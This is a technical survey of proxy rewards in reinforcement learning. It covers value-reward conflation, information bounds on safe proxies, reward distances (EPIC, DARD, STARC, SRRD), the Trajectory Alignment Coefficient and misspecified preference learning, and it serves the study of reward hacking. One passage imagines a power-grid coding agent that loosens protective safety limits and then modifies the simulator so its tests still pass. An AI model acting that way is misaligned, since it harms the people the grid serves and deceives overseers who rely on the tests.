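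This happens in the three-state example too. Take an agent that moves only half the time, both in the common state and at the instrumental goal. A full round takes 33 steps and earns 18, or 0.545 per step. If the agent follows the steepest path under the proxy with $\beta=0.2$, its frequencies first go almost straight up to the short left edge of the attainable triangle, then along that edge to the cycling policy, and from there down the long edge to the instrumental goal. Its true average reward climbs from 0.545 to 1.118 and then falls to −1, while the proxy score rises the whole way. Stopping at the right moment would have given the best policy. (Real algorithms adjust the probabilities of actions, so they may take another route.)

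### Two properties of the environment, and what happens without them

Marklund and colleagues trace the result to two properties. First, the agent cannot often visit some states with high reward, such as the terminal goal, because each visit sends it back to a long wait. Second, the agent can often visit some states that have high value but rewards well below average, such as the instrumental goal, where "stay" keeps it in place. In the conference version, they describe these as conditions on both the environment and the person's preferences, which is more accurate because the rewards come from the person.

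We can test the first property by letting the agent remain at the terminal goal. The best policy is then to go there and stay, which earns an average reward of 20 per step. A delay on the way doesn't affect this average, so several policies achieve it. The fastest has values $(0, 300, 321)$. The terminal goal now has both the highest reward and the highest value, so it also has the highest proxy reward at every $\beta$. No policy can average more than the highest reward of any state, so staying at the terminal goal remains optimal at every degree of conflation.

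The rest of the ranking is less robust. Once $\beta$ reaches about 0.008, staying at the instrumental goal ranks above cycling, so an agent whose training ends before it has learned to remain at the terminal goal could still get stuck one step short of it.

Less complete changes to the environment don't necessarily help. Suppose each visit to the terminal goal lasts several steps on average before the agent returns to the common state. With an average of four steps, the threshold falls from 0.126 to 0.102, because the larger future reward raises the value of waiting in the adjacent state. With 100 steps, the threshold rises to 0.51, and cycling wins at every $\beta$ only when the average is at least 214 steps.

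We can test the other property too. If the agent can't stay at the instrumental goal, it can only cycle or remain in the common state. Cycling then has a positive score at every $\beta$, and the conflation is harmless. But this protection disappears if the agent can easily keep returning to the instrumental goal. Suppose we add the side room from earlier, which has a reward of 0 and leads straight back to the instrumental goal. Going back and forth between the two earns a true reward of −0.5 per step, but under the proxy this loop overtakes cycling at $\beta\approx0.103$, a lower threshold than before.

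### Beyond the three states

Theorem 1 applies only to this environment, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to future work. They expect the problem to arise in many complex environments, but they prove nothing about how often it does.

The comparison of scores does carry over. Write $v_\pi$ for the average value of the states in which a policy $\pi$ spends its time, and $v_*$ for the same average under the optimal policy. For $\beta$ below 1, a policy with $v_\pi$ above $v_*$ overtakes the optimal one when

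$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} > \frac{r_*-r_\pi}{v_\pi - v_*}.$$

In the three-state example the right side is $2.118/(16.765-2.097) \approx 0.144$, which again gives $\beta\approx0.126$. If no policy has a higher average value than the optimal one, conflation can't displace the optimal policy. The open empirical question is how many realistic environments let an agent linger among promising states while giving up little true reward. A designer could check a small simulated environment by computing the ratio for every deterministic policy.

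"The worst possible policy" also sounds more alarming than the example justifies. Staying at the instrumental goal is the worst policy only because no state has a lower reward. Suppose the environment also contained a pit with a reward of −1,000, from which the agent returned to the common state. The pit would have a low value as well as a low reward, and Marklund and colleagues prove that a conflated proxy keeps the order of two states whenever reward and value rank them the same way. The agent would therefore still stay at the instrumental goal and avoid the pit. Conflation draws agents towards states that usually lead to something good, which excludes many disasters.

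However, it doesn't exclude painful means. If each step at the instrumental goal reduces reward by 10 instead of 1, with $M=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the threshold rises from 0.020 to 0.112, close to $\epsilon + 10/M$. Reversing the best policy then takes more conflation, but once it reverses, the agent causes that loss of 10 at every step, forever.

### Proxies with other errors

Conflation is one specific mistake. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) allow any mistake and ask how much a designer must tell a highly capable agent before the agent can safely optimise. In their model, each policy leads to an outcome, such as the complete future record of a power grid, and rewards are "consequentialist", meaning they depend only on the outcome. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The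 designer must specify the proxy in advance, without knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about.

They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises the output of an untrained network may rearrange the world into something nobody wanted. The model assumes that the first kind of ignorance leads to much better results than the second. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between those two levels.

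Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information the proxy must contain about the true reward, in bits, if the agent is to stay above that threshold:

$$\text{information} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D(u\,\|\,w).$$

Here $u$ is the safety threshold, on a scale where the true reward is at most 1, and $w$ is the average result of optimising an uninformed reward function, plus half its standard deviation. $D$ is the KL divergence between two coins that come up heads with probabilities $u$ and $w$. Each outcome has an average probability, across the possible environments, that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried, and $p$ is the highest of these averages.

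The factor $1/p$ arises because the agent may be unable to reach any given safe outcome. The proxy must therefore correctly identify roughly $1/p$ safe outcomes, so that the agent has backups.

The size of the bound depends heavily on the inputs. For example, with $u=0.5$, $w=0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, $D$ is about 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes. That is smaller than many photographs and not prohibitive. The argument requires far more extreme values, which Marklund and colleagues defend with the example of a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software. They suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. However, for $D$ to reach one terabyte at $u=0.5$, $w$ would have to be about $2^{-1.6\times10^{13}}$. They offer no measurement that supports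 numbers of this size.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. Human preferences are much more regular. A second theorem relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes that have the same reward, and $p$ becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help, because if similar outcomes are equally attainable in a deterministic environment, a group is as hard to reach as any of its members. This seems doubtful for broad groups. An agent can usually reach *some* outcome in which the lights stay on, even if it could never produce one particular history. When $p$ is close to 1, the bound shrinks to $D$.

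Their third result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that receives a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point. The agent starts by choosing at random among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy that fits in those bits, combined with a suitable penalty strength, makes the agent do better than it did at the start. This holds as long as the starting policies sometimes differ in how good they really are.

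The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. As the penalty begins to loosen, expected true performance rises at a rate proportional to the variance in quality among the starting policies. The proof therefore guarantees that a suitable penalty strength exists, but it provides no way to find that strength or estimate the gain.

The agent on the steepest path through the flat triangle also went from mediocre to excellent to terrible, but for a different reason. In the triangle, the designer's proxy is wrong in one identifiable way, and correcting the reward at the instrumental goal would fix it. The 2026 model has too many possible failures for the designer to list and exclude. For example, one hypothetical agent, whose proxy counts power outages and passed simulation tests, loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and then modifies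 the simulator so that the tests still pass.

All three theorems concern a proxy that the designer specifies once, before the agent learns about its environment. They don't cover an agent that keeps asking what people want and updating its proxy, which Marklund and colleagues propose as one way to reduce the risk. They also leave open whether the results apply to a model whose parameters are fixed after training, since it isn't explicitly optimising any reward when people use it.

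## Measuring the distance between a proxy and the true reward

Most proxies have no degree of conflation, because they aren't an exact mix of true reward and value, so comparing them with the true reward requires a measure that works for any two reward functions. The straight-line distance between the two functions' numbers fails because it doesn't reflect how they rank policies. In the three-state example, multiplying the true reward $(0,-1,20)$ by ten moves it about 180 without changing the ranking. Changing the −1 to a 2 moves it only 3 but makes the worst policy the best. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) adds that a reward function can be made arbitrarily close to its own negative by scaling it down, even though the negative ranks all policies in the opposite order. For example, one hundredth of the true reward is only 0.4 away from its negative.

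*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) still uses raw differences, measuring misalignment as the average absolute gap between proxy and true reward along a policy's path. For the cycling policy, this measure is 1.24 for a proxy that merely doubles the true reward, but 0.18 for the proxy $(0,2,20)$, which makes staying at the instrumental goal the best policy.

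### Worst-case regret

A better measure starts from what a proxy can do to an agent's behaviour. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's score under the true reward and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its score under the proxy. Suppose the agent switches from policy $\pi_1$ to policy $\pi_2$, which scores at least as high under the proxy. The true loss is $J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)$. Worst-case regret is the largest such loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies:

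$$\text{worst-case regret} = \max_{\hat J(\pi_2)\,\ge\,\hat J(\pi_1)} \frac{J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)}{\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)}.$$

The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and 1 if the proxy permits a switch from the best policy to the worst. The division makes the result independent of the units of reward.

In the three-state example, we can find the worst switch by hand. If the proxy doesn't already permit a switch from the best corner of the triangle to the worst, we draw the line of equal proxy score through the corner with the middle proxy score. The line crosses the opposite edge at a policy with the same proxy score as that corner, and the true loss between these two policies is the largest possible.

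| $\beta$ | Worst switch the proxy permits | True average reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | From staying in the common state to cycling with an average of 24.3 steps at the instrumental goal | 0 → −0.107 | 0.05 |
| 0.056 | From staying in the common state to staying at the instrumental goal | 0 → −1 | 0.47 |
| 0.10 | From moving only 61% of the time in the common state to staying at the instrumental goal | 0.714 → −1 | 0.81 |
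| 0.126 | From cycling to staying at the instrumental goal | 1.118 → −1 | 1.00 |

The best policy under the proxy changes only at $\beta \approx 0.126$, but the rest of the ranking is badly distorted well before that. At $\beta = 0.10$, cycling is still the best policy under the proxy, so a designer who checked only the optimum would find nothing wrong. Yet an agent that stops short of the optimum could lose as much as 81% of the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies.

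Worst-case regret is pessimistic because it is calculated for the worst possible pair of starting and stopping policies. An agent that trains to the optimum at $\beta = 0.10$ loses nothing. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive measures.

### Every imperfect proxy gets some pair of policies wrong

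If a proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders, then either they rank all policies identically, or at least one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same score. Skalse and colleagues cite this result from a 2022 theorem by Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger.

At $\beta = 0.01$, the proxy ranks the three patterns of behaviour correctly, so any disagreement with the true reward must involve a policy that randomises. One such policy always moves in the common state and leaves the instrumental goal with probability 1/24 per step. Its true average reward is −0.1, worse than staying in the common state, but its proxy score is 0.006.

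Such a pair must exist because even a slight tilt in the triangle's lines of equal score reorders some policies. If the lines aren't tilted, the two reward functions rank all policies either in the same order or in reverse.

The argument depends on a continuous range of policies. If the agent could follow only deterministic policies, the proxy would make no mistakes until $\beta$ reached about 0.056. But agents usually randomise while learning, as do language models that sample their answers.

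Every proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward misranks some pair of policies, so a useful test must measure how large the mistakes are, not just whether there are any.

### EPIC

Computing worst-case regret directly requires a search over pairs of policies, which takes a lot of computation outside toy environments. Researchers have therefore looked for distances they can calculate from the reward functions themselves. To compute each one, they remove the differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, bring both rewards to the same scale, and measure the remaining difference.

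Adam Gleave and others proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) in 2020. It removes potential shaping by comparing every reward with averages. Let $\bar R(s)$ be the average reward for leaving state $s$ when the action and the next state come from fixed distributions that the user chooses. EPIC replaces the reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\bar R(s') - \bar R(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\bar R(S)],$$

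where $S$ is a random state from the same distribution. If somebody has shaped the reward with a potential $\Phi$, the first term contains an extra $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. The next two terms contain the same quantity with the opposite sign, plus a constant, and the last term removes the constant. Every shaped version of a reward therefore ends up as the same function.

EPIC then draws random transitions and computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards. The distance is

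$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for perfectly negatively correlated ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so the rewards don't need to be rescaled first.

For rewards that depend only on the current state, the formula simplifies to $\gamma$ times the difference between the next state's reward and the average reward over states. The EPIC distance then depends only on the correlation between the two lists of state rewards. With equal weight on the three states, the proxy $(0,2,20)$ has a correlation of 0.991 with the true reward and an EPIC distance of 0.067.

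The random transitions include impossible ones, which can dominate the result. Suppose two reward functions both give a reward of one million for the impossible jump from the common state to the terminal goal. On all other transitions, one gives the true reward and the other gives its negative. The large shared reward makes the correlation almost perfect, so the EPIC distance is close to zero, even though the two reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders.

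### DARD

Blake Wulfe and others proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) in 2022 to reduce this dependence on impossible transitions. It draws next states from the environment's own transition probabilities:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\right].$$

Here $S'$ is a state that might follow $s$, and $S''$ is a state that might follow $s'$. DARD then uses the same correlation distance as EPIC.

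The last term is still a problem because it includes the reward for going from $S'$ to $S''$, a step the environment may not allow. For example, suppose $s$ is the common state, the action is "move", and $s'$ is the instrumental goal. $S'$ can be the common state, since the agent may remain there, and $S''$ can be the terminal goal, since it follows the instrumental goal. The last term then includes the reward for going straight from the common state to the terminal goal.

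Skalse and colleagues use this defect to construct a counterexample. Three states follow one another in a fixed loop whatever the agent does. Two reward functions give zero for every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. Every policy therefore scores zero under both, but the DARD distance between them is positive.

### STARC

Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) is a family of distances that removes next-state redistribution as well as shaping. One way to do this is to choose any fixed policy $\pi$, calculate its expected discounted return $V^\pi(s)$ from each state, and replace the reward with

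$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right],$$

where $S'$ follows the environment's transition probabilities. The result is the expected gain or loss from taking action $a$ once before returning to $\pi$. Averaging over next states removes redistribution, and impossible transitions drop out because they have probability zero. Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ lowers $V^\pi$ by exactly $\Phi$, so it cancels too. The policy needn't be a good one, and a uniformly random policy will do.

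Next, one divides each standardised reward by its size, $n(c(R))$, unless that size is zero, and takes the distance between the results:

$$d(R_1,R_2) = m\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\ \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right).$$

The size $n$ can be any norm, such as Euclidean length, and the distance $m$ can come from any norm or be the angle between the two rewards. The distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way.

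Skalse and colleagues prove that every distance in the family is sound and complete. Soundness means that worst-case regret is at most some constant $U$ times the distance, so a small distance rules out large losses. Completeness means that worst-case regret is also at least some positive constant $L$ times the distance, so it cannot be negligible when the distance is large. (Completeness also requires the distance between any two trivial rewards to be zero.) Any two distances with both properties are within constant factors of each other, and the researchers conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially.

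Soundness has a short proof for one member of the family. Let both the size and the distance be a range of scores, meaning the gap between the best and worst policy. After dividing by their ranges, call the two score functions $j$ and $\hat j$, and let $d$ be the range of $j - \hat j$. For any switch from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ that the proxy permits,

$$j(\pi_1) - j(\pi_2) = \big[(j-\hat j)(\pi_1) - (j-\hat j)(\pi_2)\big] + \big[\hat j(\pi_1)-\hat j(\pi_2)\big] \le d + 0.$$

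The first bracket can't exceed the range of $j - \hat j$, and the second can't be positive because $\pi_2$ scores at least as high under the proxy. Worst-case regret is therefore at most $d$, and $U=1$. But computing these ranges requires finding the best and worst policies under three reward functions, which the other distances avoid.

### How much the constants hide

The guarantees don't limit how large $U$ or how small $L$ may be, and both depend on the environment. The three-state example shows why this matters:

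| Proxy | Worst-case regret | EPIC distance | Score-range distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflated, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| Conflated, $\beta = 0.10$ | 0.81 | 0.038 | 1.11 |
| $(0, 2, 20)$ | 1.00 | 0.067 | 1.47 |
| $(0, -25, 20)$ | 0.53 | 0.269 | 0.54 |

Because rewards here depend only on the state and the score is average reward, the STARC recipe removes only an added constant. With Euclidean lengths, halving the STARC distance puts it on the same 0 to 1 scale as EPIC and gives the same numbers. On that scale, regret is about 21 times the distance for the proxy with $\beta = 0.10$ but only twice the distance for $(0,-25,20)$. A designer who chose between the last two proxies by Euclidean distance would pick $(0,2,20)$, which has almost twice the regret of the other.

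This happens because the triangle is flat, so a turn of 5.6 degrees, which is a distance of only 0.049, reverses the best policy. The score-range distance accounts for this shape and puts the two proxies in the right order. All STARC distances are equivalent up to constants, but those constants can determine which of two proxies looks safer.

### What EPIC offers in return

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is not sound in their sense, but they do prove a different bound for it. If $\pi_2$ scores at least as high as $\pi_1$ under the proxy, then

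$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2) \le U\cdot \|R\|\cdot D_{\text{EPIC}},$$

where $\|R\|$ is the Euclidean length of the true reward. It compares the loss with the size of the numbers in the reward function, whereas soundness compares it with what the agent could gain or lose. A huge reward for an impossible transition makes $\|R\|$ huge, and the bound then permits any loss that the environment allows.

EPIC has no completeness guarantee either. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions can rank policies identically under all transition probabilities and still have a positive EPIC distance. An earlier example is one such pair. In the first reward function, a single action in a single state earns 1 or 0.5 depending on where it leads, and everything else earns nothing. The second swaps the two amounts. The swap can change the action's expected reward, so it is more than next-state redistribution.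 But that expected reward is positive under any transition probabilities, so the ranking never changes.

EPIC's advantage is that it needs no knowledge of the environment's dynamics. Its bound holds with the same constant for all transition probabilities and starting distributions. This is useful to someone checking a reward before knowing where an agent will use it, particularly because redistribution is harmless only under the exact transition probabilities it was designed for. A STARC distance of zero in one environment therefore does not guarantee a small distance in another.

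Skalse and colleagues reply that their method needs only samples of transitions, which reinforcement learning needs anyway, and that one can measure the distance in whichever environment matters. I find this convincing for a known simulator, but much less convincing for an assistant that will meet situations nobody has simulated.

### Tests in random environments and a robot arm

Skalse and colleagues tested how well these distances correlate with regret. They generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and calculated 223 measures for each of 49,152 pairs of random reward functions. With Euclidean lengths throughout, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC.

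The choice of norm also mattered. Replacing Euclidean length with the sum of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. EPIC's correlation fell to 0.052 with one combination of norms based on the largest single difference. STARC's way of standardising beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations of size and distance measures.

The experiment measured regret only for optimal policies, not the worst-case regret that the theorems bound. Random rewards may also represent real proxies poorly, since real proxies usually resemble the true reward in most states and are wrong in a few. The result is good evidence that STARC tracks the outcome of full optimisation better than EPIC in a typical small environment, but it does not show how well STARC performs on the unusual proxies that cause problems.

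A second experiment used Reacher, a simulated robot arm. Its states and actions are continuous, so the distance can only be estimated by sampling. The exact distance would range from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposite ones, with unrelated rewards at 1.41.

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| Same reward with random potential shaping | 0.90 |
| Reward with an added second target | 1.26 |
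| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The values are in the expected order, but the first should be exactly 0. Skalse and colleagues attribute this error to sampling, since the calculation sums absolute values and so counts all noise as positive distance. That doesn't explain why the estimate for the negative reward is too low, at 1.71 instead of 2. Independent noise in the two standardised rewards would explain both errors, because it makes any two reward functions look less related and moves every estimate towards 1.41. Either way, a designer can't tell from an estimate of 0.90 in this setting whether a proxy is harmless.

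### When the data leave out most transitions

EPIC is also less reliable when users estimate its averages from a limited sample. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, illustrate the problem with a grid of 100 cells. There are at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between cells, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring cell can make fewer than 400 of them.

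One experiment took a constant reward in an environment with eight states and one action, added random shaping, and used EPIC to standardise one transition's reward 1,000 times. Since all these rewards are equivalent, the standardised value should always be the same. It was the same when the sample included every transition, but its standard deviation was 2.84 when about a third of the transitions were missing and 7.36 when about 77% were missing.

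Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), keeps the correlation step but changes the standardisation:

$$\begin{aligned} C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') &- \big[\bar R(s\to F)+\gamma\,\bar R(F\to G)\big]\\ &+ \gamma\big[\bar R(s'\to F')+\gamma\,\bar R(F'\to G')\big]\\ &- \gamma\big[\bar R(X\to Y)+\gamma\,\bar R(Y\to G')\big] + \gamma\,\bar R(X\to G). \end{aligned}$$

Each $\bar R$ is the average reward for going from the first group of states to the second. $F$ and $G$ contain the states one and two steps after $s$, and $F'$ and $G'$ contain those one and two steps after $s'$. $X$ covers all starting states in the sample, and $Y$ covers the states that follow them. Most of the terms use steps that agents actually take, so the sample is likely to contain them. The extra terms cancel the potentials that would otherwise remain from these steps.

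Nyanhongo and colleagues derive upper limits on the error that leftover shaping can cause. If $M$ is the largest potential and $Z$ the largest unshaped reward, the limits are $M/3Z$ for SRRD, $2M/3Z$ for DARD and $M/Z$ for EPIC. They assume that the sample contains almost all the steps that follow the environment's dynamics. A smaller limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

Tests on 20-by-20 grids compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself, so the correct distance was again zero. SRRD approached zero with less data than DARD or EPIC did. When the agent could step only to neighbouring cells, the sample contained less than 10% of the conceivable transitions, and EPIC did almost as badly as a correlation with no standardisation.

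They also used the distances to identify which agent had produced a piece of behaviour, by comparing that agent's reward function with those of known agents. They tested this in seven settings, ranging from grids to StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. Some gains were large, such as 78.3% accuracy against EPIC's 63.7% in a drone combat simulation, but many were only a few percentage points.

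These tests didn't include STARC. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating a policy's value takes repeated computation, which comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid. Recognising an agent is also a different task from predicting regret, so the results don't show that SRRD is better at identifying a dangerous proxy.

### Comparing a proxy with a person's ranking

All these distances need the true reward in numerical form. That works for theory and for benchmarks, but a designer who had the true reward could simply use it. Muslimani and colleagues propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which needs only a person's ranking of some examples of behaviour. For each pair of examples, one checks whether the person and the reward function agree about which is better:

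$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts pairs that tie only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that tie only for the person. The coefficient runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Shaping can't change the coefficient in a task that never ends, provided the examples in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

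In a driving example, a safe trip earns a return of 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time earns 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, whereas a sensible person would prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs of policies, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

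One weakness of the coefficient is that it counts mistakes without weighting them by importance. In the example, if the car can't yet drive without sometimes crashing, the one wrongly ranked pair determines whether it leaves the garage. The coefficient also depends on which examples are ranked. For the conflated proxy with $\beta = 0.05$, ranking the three patterns of behaviour in the three-state example gives a perfect coefficient of 1, although worst-case regret is already about 0.38.

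Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had experience of reinforcement learning, using a small grid world in which an agent has to find food and water. Participants saw a ranking of 12 examples, supposedly from an expert, then repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They picked the one that led to better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. On a scale from 1 to 7, their reported mental workload fell from 3.19 with only the reward functions to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the chart added.

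That is a substantial gain, but the conditions favoured the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues derived the "expert" ranking from the same task score they used to decide which policies were better. A real expert would make mistakes, and they didn't count the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses the coefficient to evaluate reward functions written with the help of language models. In its method, a language model proposes the features of a reward, and their weights are then learned from preferences between imagined outcomes. In one test, the goal was to give insulin to a simulated diabetes patient while minimising health risks. A language model labelled the preferences from a realistic written description of that goal. The resulting reward functions had an average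 coefficient of 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward function directly from the same description. Each average covers only three runs, and the 0.27 average has a standard error of 0.29.

They calculated these coefficients from 500 examples of behaviour and chose this measure partly because training a policy on each candidate reward would have taken too much compute. However, the examples came from agents being trained on the *true* reward. That training doesn't encourage the strange behaviour that a flawed proxy overrates, so a proxy with a high coefficient here could still overrate such behaviour.

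### Low test error, high regret

The same gap affects any reward learned from data. Researchers usually check a learned reward against correct labels on examples held back from training. Skalse and colleagues object that this only establishes accuracy on the test distribution, and an agent that optimises the reward will move to a different distribution.

In the three-state example, for instance, suppose the test data come from someone who always cycles, and the learned reward is $(0,2,20)$. This reward is exactly right in 16 of every 17 steps and explains 97.6% of the variance in the true reward. But the agent that optimises it stays at the instrumental goal forever, and worst-case regret is 1.

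The test error falls further if the agent waits longer in the common state. If "move" succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, the learned reward is wrong in one step out of 1,002, and its average absolute error is 0.003. The best policy under it is still the worst one under the true reward, so no fixed level of test error is safe in all environments.

For any single environment, a small enough error guarantees low regret, as long as the test data cover every state and action. How small it must be depends on how often the rarest of them appear in the data. A large error in a state that makes up a tiny share of the test data barely raises the measured error, but an agent may later spend all its time in that state.

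### A slightly wrong model of the person

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, which requires a model of how rewards produce actions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when that model is slightly wrong. They measure this with a STARC distance scaled to run from 0 to 1.

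They show that if a model's predicted behaviour changes continuously with reward, as it does under Boltzmann rationality, then however small a difference in behaviour you allow, there are two reward functions whose predicted behaviour differs by less than that and whose distance is as close to 1 as you like.

People who barely respond to their rewards can behave almost identically even when their goals are opposite. Suppose one person has the true reward of the three-state example and another has its exact negative, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Both choose so noisily that a difference of 1,000 units of future reward shifts their odds by a factor of only about 2.7. The first leaves the instrumental goal 50.06% of the time and the second 49.2%. Their choices are even closer in the common state. An observer would need thousands of observations to tell them apart, and a small error in the model could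 easily hide the difference.

Requiring every reward function to have the same overall size doesn't exclude such cases, because one can add a large amount of shaping to a tiny reward. The total is then as large as required, but the part that affects behaviour stays tiny.

Errors in the model's parameters can also be serious. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, and actions affect the next state, then no model that ignores shaping can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same holds for even a slight error in the transition probabilities if the model ignores redistribution. The common models ignore both shaping and redistribution. This is worrying because published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely.

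Under Skalse and Abate's formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal rewards have a distance of about 0.71. They therefore overstate the difference when they describe a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated. An angle of 60 degrees is still large enough to matter, since 5.6 degrees was enough to reverse the best policy in the three-state example.

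These theorems describe the worst case over all possible reward functions. In the earlier examples with a changed discount factor and changed success rates, a tiny error produced a large distance only when the potentials, or the rewards for particular outcomes, were enormous. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting which rewards a method may infer could avoid some of the problem, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. In their longer 2024 treatment, they also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and others, in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

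## How learning from human choices mixes value into reward

The usual method of fitting a reward function to human choices, which Paul Christiano and others popularised in 2017, shows a person two short clips of behaviour and asks which she prefers. After many comparisons, an algorithm looks for the reward function that makes her choices most likely. That requires a rule for turning rewards into choices, and Van Roy describes the common one, the logit model. Each clip gets a score, and the person picks clip $h$ over clip $h'$ with probability

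$$\sigma\big(\text{score}(h)-\text{score}(h')\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If the scores are equal, she picks at random. She has a 73% chance of picking the higher-scoring clip if it leads by 1, and a 95% chance if it leads by 3.

The standard method scores each clip by its partial return, which is the sum of the rewards in the clip. This assumes that the person comparing clips ignores what would happen after they end. Suppose one chess clip stops just before White gives checkmate and another stops just before White is checkmated. Neither clip includes the win or loss, so both have a partial return of zero. Under this assumption, someone who wants White to win would be indifferent between them, but in practice almost everyone with that goal would prefer the first.

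Marklund and Van Roy propose that people also count what they expect next. For a clip through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, the two scores are

$$\text{partial return} = r(s_0)+\dots+r(s_{n-1})+r(s_n),$$
$$\text{bootstrapped return} = r(s_0)+\dots+r(s_{n-1})+V(s_n).$$

The value $V(s_n)$ already includes the reward in the last state, so it replaces that reward in the sum. $V$ is the person's own estimate and may be wrong. The problem arises when people choose by bootstrapped return but the algorithm assumes they choose by partial return.

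### Two-state clips turn value into reward

Take the shortest useful clips, with two states each, and let both clips in a pair start in the same state $s_0$. One ends in $s_1$ and the other in $s_1'$. The reward at the start cancels, so the person picks the first clip with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(s_0)+V(s_1)-r(s_0)-V(s_1')\big)=\sigma\big(V(s_1)-V(s_1')\big).$$

The shared start also cancels out of the algorithm's prediction, which becomes $\sigma(\hat r(s_1)-\hat r(s_1'))$. The two expressions are the same except that one has $\hat r$ where the other has $V$.

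With unlimited data, the algorithm will match the person's choice probabilities. If the person picks the first clip with probability $p$ and the model predicts $q$, the average penalty is $-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q=p$. Setting $\hat r=V$ makes every prediction correct, so any best-fitting reward must do the same. Because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, equal probabilities imply equal differences, so $\hat r(s_1)-\hat r(s_1')=V(s_1)-V(s_1')$ for every pair compared. If chains of comparisons link all the states, adding the differences along them shows that $\hat r$ equals $V$ plus a constant.

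This is Theorem 2 of Marklund and colleagues. If the person's estimates of value are correct, the learned proxy has the maximum degree of conflation, 1, and no separate component for the true reward.

In the three-state example, two kinds of comparison are enough to link the states. Suppose the person's choices are noisy, so that a lead of 10 units multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7. She would then choose as follows:

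| Comparison | If only reward counts | If value counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the instrumental goal, over remaining in the common state | 48% | 84% |
| Reaching the terminal goal, over staying at the instrumental goal | 89% | 55% |

An algorithm that is given 84% and 55% and assumes partial return will infer differences in reward of about 16.8 for the first step and 2.1 for the second. These are actually the differences in value, while the true differences in reward are −1 and 21.

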